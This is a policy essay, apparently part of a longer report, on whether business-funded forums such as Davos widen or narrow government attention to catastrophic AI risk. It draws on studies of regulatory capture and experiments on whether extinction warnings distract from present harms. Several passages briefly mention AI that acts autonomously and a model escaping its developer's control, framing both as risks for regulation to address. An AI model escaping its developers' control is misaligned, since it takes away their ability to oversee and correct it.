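Nobody elected the scientists at Pugwash or Asilomar, and few came from poor countries. Their funders also had their own interests. Musk helped found OpenAI in the same year as the Puerto Rico meeting, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, has invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic. Government funding can be just as problematic. *University-Government-Foundation Collaboration on Arms Control and Security Policy in the United States* (Evangelista, 2025) describes secret government funding for university research on peace and security that lasted into the 1960s. Gleckman's complaint that conveners choose participants without accepted rules applies to these meetings as much as to the WEF.

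Defenders of these meetings can reply that the soundness of a technical argument doesn't depend on who funded the meeting. Anyone can check whether missile defences encourage a rival to build more warheads, and Soviet scientists did so despite having strong reasons to distrust Americans. Scientists who publish their reasons are also easier to challenge than executives who speak to a minister in private.

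This reply works well for questions of fact but less well for the choice of subject, since a donor who fears extinction will pay for meetings about extinction. Scientists can also estimate the danger without being able to settle how much economic growth a country should give up for safety, a choice for which governments have to answer to the public.

### What a few cases can show

Rani chose the missile treaty because it looked like a big success. A reader who studies arms control objected that a case picked for its outcome is weak evidence of what such meetings usually achieve. Rani replied that the aim was to find out how much the meetings can achieve at their best, which matters if a few large successes account for most of their value. Both are right, since the case shows one way scientists can influence a treaty but not how often it works. The Wilson Center reports that sceptics see little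 effect from the many funded projects on nuclear risk, and that the Ford Foundation, which had supported Pugwash in the 1960s, lost confidence in such work in the 1990s.

Four or five cases are also too few to separate causes that occur together. Pugwash combined expertise, a single subject, personal trust and a Soviet leadership that already wanted an agreement. Testing the effect of expertise alone would require two similar meetings, one with expertise and one without, held at about the same time on the same subject, and no such pair exists.

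Evangelista points out that Chinese and American citizens have far more contact than Soviet and American ones did, so a meeting of scientists is less special than it was in 1957. Evangelista also asks whether Chinese scientists have the access to leaders that Soviet ones had. At least one may, since Xi Jinping wrote to Yao in June 2024 to praise his work in education. But the published letter was about training scientists, not the red lines that Yao had signed in Beijing three months earlier.

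## Arguments that business-funded forums widen or narrow attention to catastrophic AI risk

The scientists at Pugwash met to discuss a danger they had already agreed was serious. At a forum that companies pay for, catastrophic AI risk competes for time with hundreds of other subjects. There are plausible arguments both that such forums lower its share of official attention and that they raise it. Each argument depends on several steps, some with much better evidence than others.

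### Members who sell or buy AI

The simplest argument that business-funded forums narrow attention to catastrophic risk is that their funding comes from companies that sell AI or hope to profit from using it. Forum staff want these companies to keep funding them, so they plan sessions on adopting AI. Ministers who attend go home thinking of AI mainly as an economic opportunity and spend less time on catastrophic risk.

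The evidence for the early steps is good. Most reports the WEF's AI alliance published in the first half of 2026 were about adoption. The theme of the WEF's June meeting in Dalian, China, was "Innovating at Scale". Xinhua's *2026 Summer Davos highlights innovation, sustainability, cooperation* (2026) listed the problems with AI that participants would discuss: unequal access, privacy and security, and information overload. In September the WEF's website carried *From AI disruption to diffusion* (2026), in which the head of Coursera, a company that sells AI courses, wrote about building AI into everyday work.

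The effect on ministers is much harder to show. The Indian government put development first at the New Delhi summit for its own reasons, and any government that wants an AI industry might do the same. Comparing ministers who go to Davos with those who stay home wouldn't show the forum's effect, because the ones who go are probably already more interested in business.

### Consensus and voluntary promises

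A forum with 973 partners has good reason to avoid statements that many of them would reject. Experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, so drafters may leave the risk out and give officials a text that covers only points everyone accepts.

But consensus does not always remove frightening claims, and it seems to weaken obligations more than warnings. The Bletchley declaration and the Asilomar principles both needed wide agreement, and both mention catastrophic risk. Neither provides any means of stopping a company from building a dangerous system.

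A related argument is that voluntary measures take the place of binding rules. A forum can't make law, so it promotes pledges and guidelines, and officials who find these reassuring may put off legislation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes AI companies asking the US government for relief from regulation in return for voluntary cooperation, and citing competition with China as a reason.

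Voluntary promises can also lead to binding rules, as when the EU's code of practice built on the promises companies made in Seoul. And they don't necessarily draw attention away from catastrophic risk. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most of the safety frameworks that leading AI companies have published concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks and AI that acts autonomously. Only a minority cover other harms, such as large-scale discrimination. The frameworks differ in firmness, with some companies saying they might delete a dangerous model and others only that they would pause its development. Promises like these could increase the share of official attention that goes to catastrophic risk and still leave governments doing less about it.

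### Which critics are missing

Business participants at Davos far outnumber researchers. One argument is that ministers who don't meet critics of the AI industry there won't take up the critics' concerns.

The critics want different things, which weakens this argument. Many care most about surveillance, biased decisions or working conditions, and some regard talk of extinction as a distraction. Inviting more of these critics would make Davos more representative but could well reduce the share of time spent on catastrophic risk, while inviting more independent safety researchers would probably increase it. The WEF has already given a formal position to Yoshua Bengio, one of the best known of those researchers.

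### Company heads, insurers and rivals

One argument that these forums widen attention to catastrophic AI risk is that the heads of AI companies can meet presidents and prime ministers, and several of those executives believe the danger is real. Ministers will find it harder to ignore the people building the systems than to ignore campaigners. Something like this happened at Downing Street in May 2023.

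But it happened without a forum, and company heads have had other platforms since. Dario Amodei spoke at Davos in January 2026 but published his longest warning, a 20,000-word essay, the following Monday, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. That September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI took their warnings to the United Nations, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Davos may still help them reach finance ministers, leaders of smaller countries and other companies, but it probably adds little to their access to Washington or London.

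Insurers, banks and manufacturers also belong to business forums, and they might press AI companies and governments to prevent a catastrophe because they would lose a great deal in one. But a company acts on a risk only if it expects to pay for it. Insurers can exclude AI damage from their policies, and they would face no claims after human extinction. Banks can also earn fees from AI companies' loans and share sales.

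*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that competing AI companies mostly plan to deal with catastrophic risks when they arise. It suggests that governments require these companies to buy insurance against such risks, so that insurers would insist on minimum safety measures. If insurers were already applying that pressure, the case for requiring insurance would be much weaker. Forum members' exposure to losses could become a strong reason for forums to pay more attention to catastrophic risk, but probably only after governments had changed the law.

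Forums also give rivals a place to meet when official talks stall. Participants might change their minds in private, and no company would have to make the first move in public. But competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and a pact to delay new models could look like a plan to limit supply. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that many kinds of safety cooperation would survive legal scrutiny, but that companies avoid detailed talks with competitors because they are unsure what the law allows. A forum can't remove this uncertainty, but governments can do more. In the United States, for example, the Defense Production Act may protect companies that carry out a voluntary agreement under it.

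Some talks take place without such forums. In September 2026, OpenAI representatives told reporters that they had discussed a pause in development with Anthropic, Google and others, according to ABC News. The United States and China had also begun an official dialogue on AI by then. A private meeting place would matter more if those contacts broke down.

### Interviews about regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies' influence on policymakers leads to rules that serve the companies at the public's expense. The term doesn't cover bad rules that companies had no part in, or good rules that they helped to write.

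The best-known study of capture in AI policy is *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). It is based on 17 anonymous interviews of 40 to 60 minutes, held in January and February 2024. The interviewees included current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. Most were American, and a few were from Britain and the EU. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI.

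The table gives the channels of influence that experts most often considered important.

| Channel | How it works | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer officials towards certain problems and solutions | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbyists and executives talk to officials at meetings, dinners and panels | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies fund researchers or give them computing power | 10 |
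| Information management | Companies withhold facts or release only favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials defer to executives' expertise or prestige | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies pay for content or host events with news outlets | 7 |

Some of the examples sound a lot like what happens at Davos. One expert described company workshops that framed for policymakers which AI harms deserved attention. Another said politicians liked to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Companies also told officials that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China, or presented their own safety policies as a model for future rules.

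The 15 out of 17 experts who named agenda-setting when asked which channels mattered most had first been shown a list that included it. Their answers show that they thought the channel important, but do not measure how often companies succeeded in using it. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured US policy. The sample was not random, and the study covers one country at an early stage of its AI policy. It did not measure the influence of the WEF or any similar forum.

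Most of them worried that corporate influence would produce weak rules or no rules. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to hold back competitors.

More recent work supports the same conclusion. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 ways companies can capture policy and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They chose 25 of the articles from an expert-compiled collection and sampled the other 75 from Reuters coverage around the first three AI summits. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it amounts to red tape (15). Both are arguments against regulation in general, so they would tend to weaken rules on catastrophic risk along with other rules.

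These counts depend heavily on judgement. Before discussing their answers, the two people who read each article had chosen exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common in 35. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs, and neither study measured what share of official attention goes to catastrophic risk. The studies make it more credible that companies try to set the agenda, but they do not show whether a forum helps them succeed.

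### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* notes that existential risk had by then been discussed in the White House and Downing Street, which some critics thought was already too much. If they were right, a forum that reduced attention to catastrophic risk might be beneficial.

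Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested for such distraction in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, one group read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, a second group read five about its present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a fourth read nothing. Participants then rated what AI was capable of. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

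Reading about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. The closest result to a distraction effect came in the second study, where ratings of how much present harms would matter fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This just missed the usual threshold for significance after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.051), and the larger third study found no such fall. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

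This is good evidence against the claim that frightening headlines make ordinary people forget about bias or job losses. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

A person can raise two ratings from 5 to 6 at once, but a summit's time is limited. If ministers have eight hours and spend two on loss of control, six remain for everything else. Staff and budgets are limited too. When the British government turned its AI Safety Institute towards security threats, it dropped bias and freedom of speech from the institute's work. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, whereas officials hear from lobbyists and colleagues for months. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but does not settle questions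 about institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

The limit is not always strict, since organisers can add parallel sessions, and the ministers in Seoul wrote a longer statement than the one at Bletchley. For Davos, the more relevant question is whether hearing about productivity makes officials pay less attention to catastrophic risk. The group in Hoes and Gilardi's experiment that read about AI's benefits could offer some initial evidence, but their published analysis concentrates on the headlines about existential risk. A much better test would be to brief officials on AI adoption and then have them divide a fixed budget or a day's programme.

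*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, argues that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If this is right, a forum that talks mainly about jobs could indirectly increase support for regulating AI, even as catastrophic risk takes up a smaller share of the discussion. Whether the resulting laws covered catastrophic risk would depend on who wrote them.

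### When a warning may suit the company

Many critics worry that large AI companies warn of catastrophe because it helps them. Such warnings could make their products seem powerful, distract from present harms, or lead to rules that only big companies can afford to follow. If so, a forum that lets these companies warn ministers would widen attention to catastrophic risk, but for the companies' own benefit.

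People on both left and right hold this view. In *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026), the columnist Erick Erickson compares AI with American aviation, where the Civil Aeronautics Board approved no new major airline in 40 years. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk was again drawing attention away from present dangers, such as military AI. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, so they had a financial interest in how investors saw them.

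Officials are poorly placed to judge warnings about catastrophic AI risk. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to the companies that have it, and those companies have a stake in the outcome. A private meeting at Davos makes this worse because nobody else is there to disagree.

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) makes two main arguments for the claim in its title. The first is that independent experts are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The second is that some company heads held these views long before they had anything to sell. Amodei was discussing the danger with other safety enthusiasts in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

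These replies work well against the claim that companies invented the risk. They are less relevant to the rules companies propose, because someone can sincerely fear a disaster and still prefer the remedy that burdens their own company least. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out, though large ones have often used existing rules to their advantage. According to Lawfare, Amodei has argued that regulation should exempt smaller companies that are not building the most advanced models. Such an exemption protects start-ups, but not necessarily his company's nearest rivals.

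Two of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed gave reasons why companies would not seek barriers to entry. One said AI developers had not yet turned their products into successful businesses, a reason that has clearly weakened since early 2024. The other made an argument that still seems right, that regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars, because the cost already keeps most competitors out.

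A bill that Anthropic was promoting in October 2026 is an example of what a company might ask for. It would let the government block a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Merchant (2026) calls the bill "a bad joke" in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, which quotes these terms from Politico.

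The bill poorly fits the theory that regulation serves as a barrier to competitors, because a government could seldom prove an imminent risk of that size. It looks more like the weak rules that most of the experts feared in 2024, though it is almost entirely about catastrophe. A company's warning can therefore widen attention to catastrophic risk and still produce a law that rarely applies. Ministers who hear such a warning at Davos could ask the speaker which of their own company's models the proposed rule would have delayed.

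### Signs to watch in Davos and Geneva

The next two tests are the Davos meeting in January 2027 and the AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June. The table compares possible signs with what happened last time.

| Where to look | Last time | Sign of widening | Sign of narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official AI sessions at Davos | A popular session reached loss of control near the end | Catastrophic risk is the main subject of a larger share of sessions | The share falls, or the subject moves to side events |
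| The WEF's next Global Risks Report | Mostly retraining, social protection and education as remedies | Licensing, audits or similar controls return, as in 2024 | Jobs take up even more of the discussion of AI |
| Company heads at Davos | No joint commitment | A joint promise with a date and outside checks | General support for responsible AI |
| Insurers and banks | No known joint demand on AI companies | They refuse cover or loans without safety tests | They discuss AI only as a way to cut costs |
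| The Geneva declaration | No paragraph mainly on the most capable models' risks in New Delhi | Thresholds for severe risk, with someone responsible for them | Only voluntary measures on access and growth |

Someone would need to sort the sessions in the 2026 and 2027 Davos programmes, excluding side events, by the same rule, preferably without knowing which year each session came from.

Company heads' warnings and an Anthropic engineer's public resignation put catastrophic AI risk in the news in September 2026, so any large meeting on AI would probably discuss it more. More discussion at Davos would therefore not prove that the WEF was leading. Comparing Davos with parliamentary hearings and UN meetings from the same months would be a better test. If the subject's share of discussion grows much faster at those hearings and meetings than at Davos, the WEF is probably holding back discussion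 of it, or at least following slowly.

For Geneva, the order of events will matter most. The Swiss government set the summit's strategic direction in August 2026, five months before Davos, and appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to run it, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). A month earlier, the Swiss minister Albert Rösti had spoken for about 40 countries at the UN's first global dialogue on AI governance. The threats he named were arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions, as La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports. For the summit, he stressed wider participation, including by developing countries. He also called for what Swissinfo's report on the speech termed a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process in AI governance, which could include campaigners, companies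 or both.

Rösti named neither mass death nor loss of control among the threats. If a Swiss draft from before January adds either one, Davos was not the cause. If one first appears in the spring, in unusual wording that a Davos working group had already published, that would be good evidence that the WEF widened the agenda. Without that wording, Gianotti's own contacts among scientists would be at least as likely an explanation.
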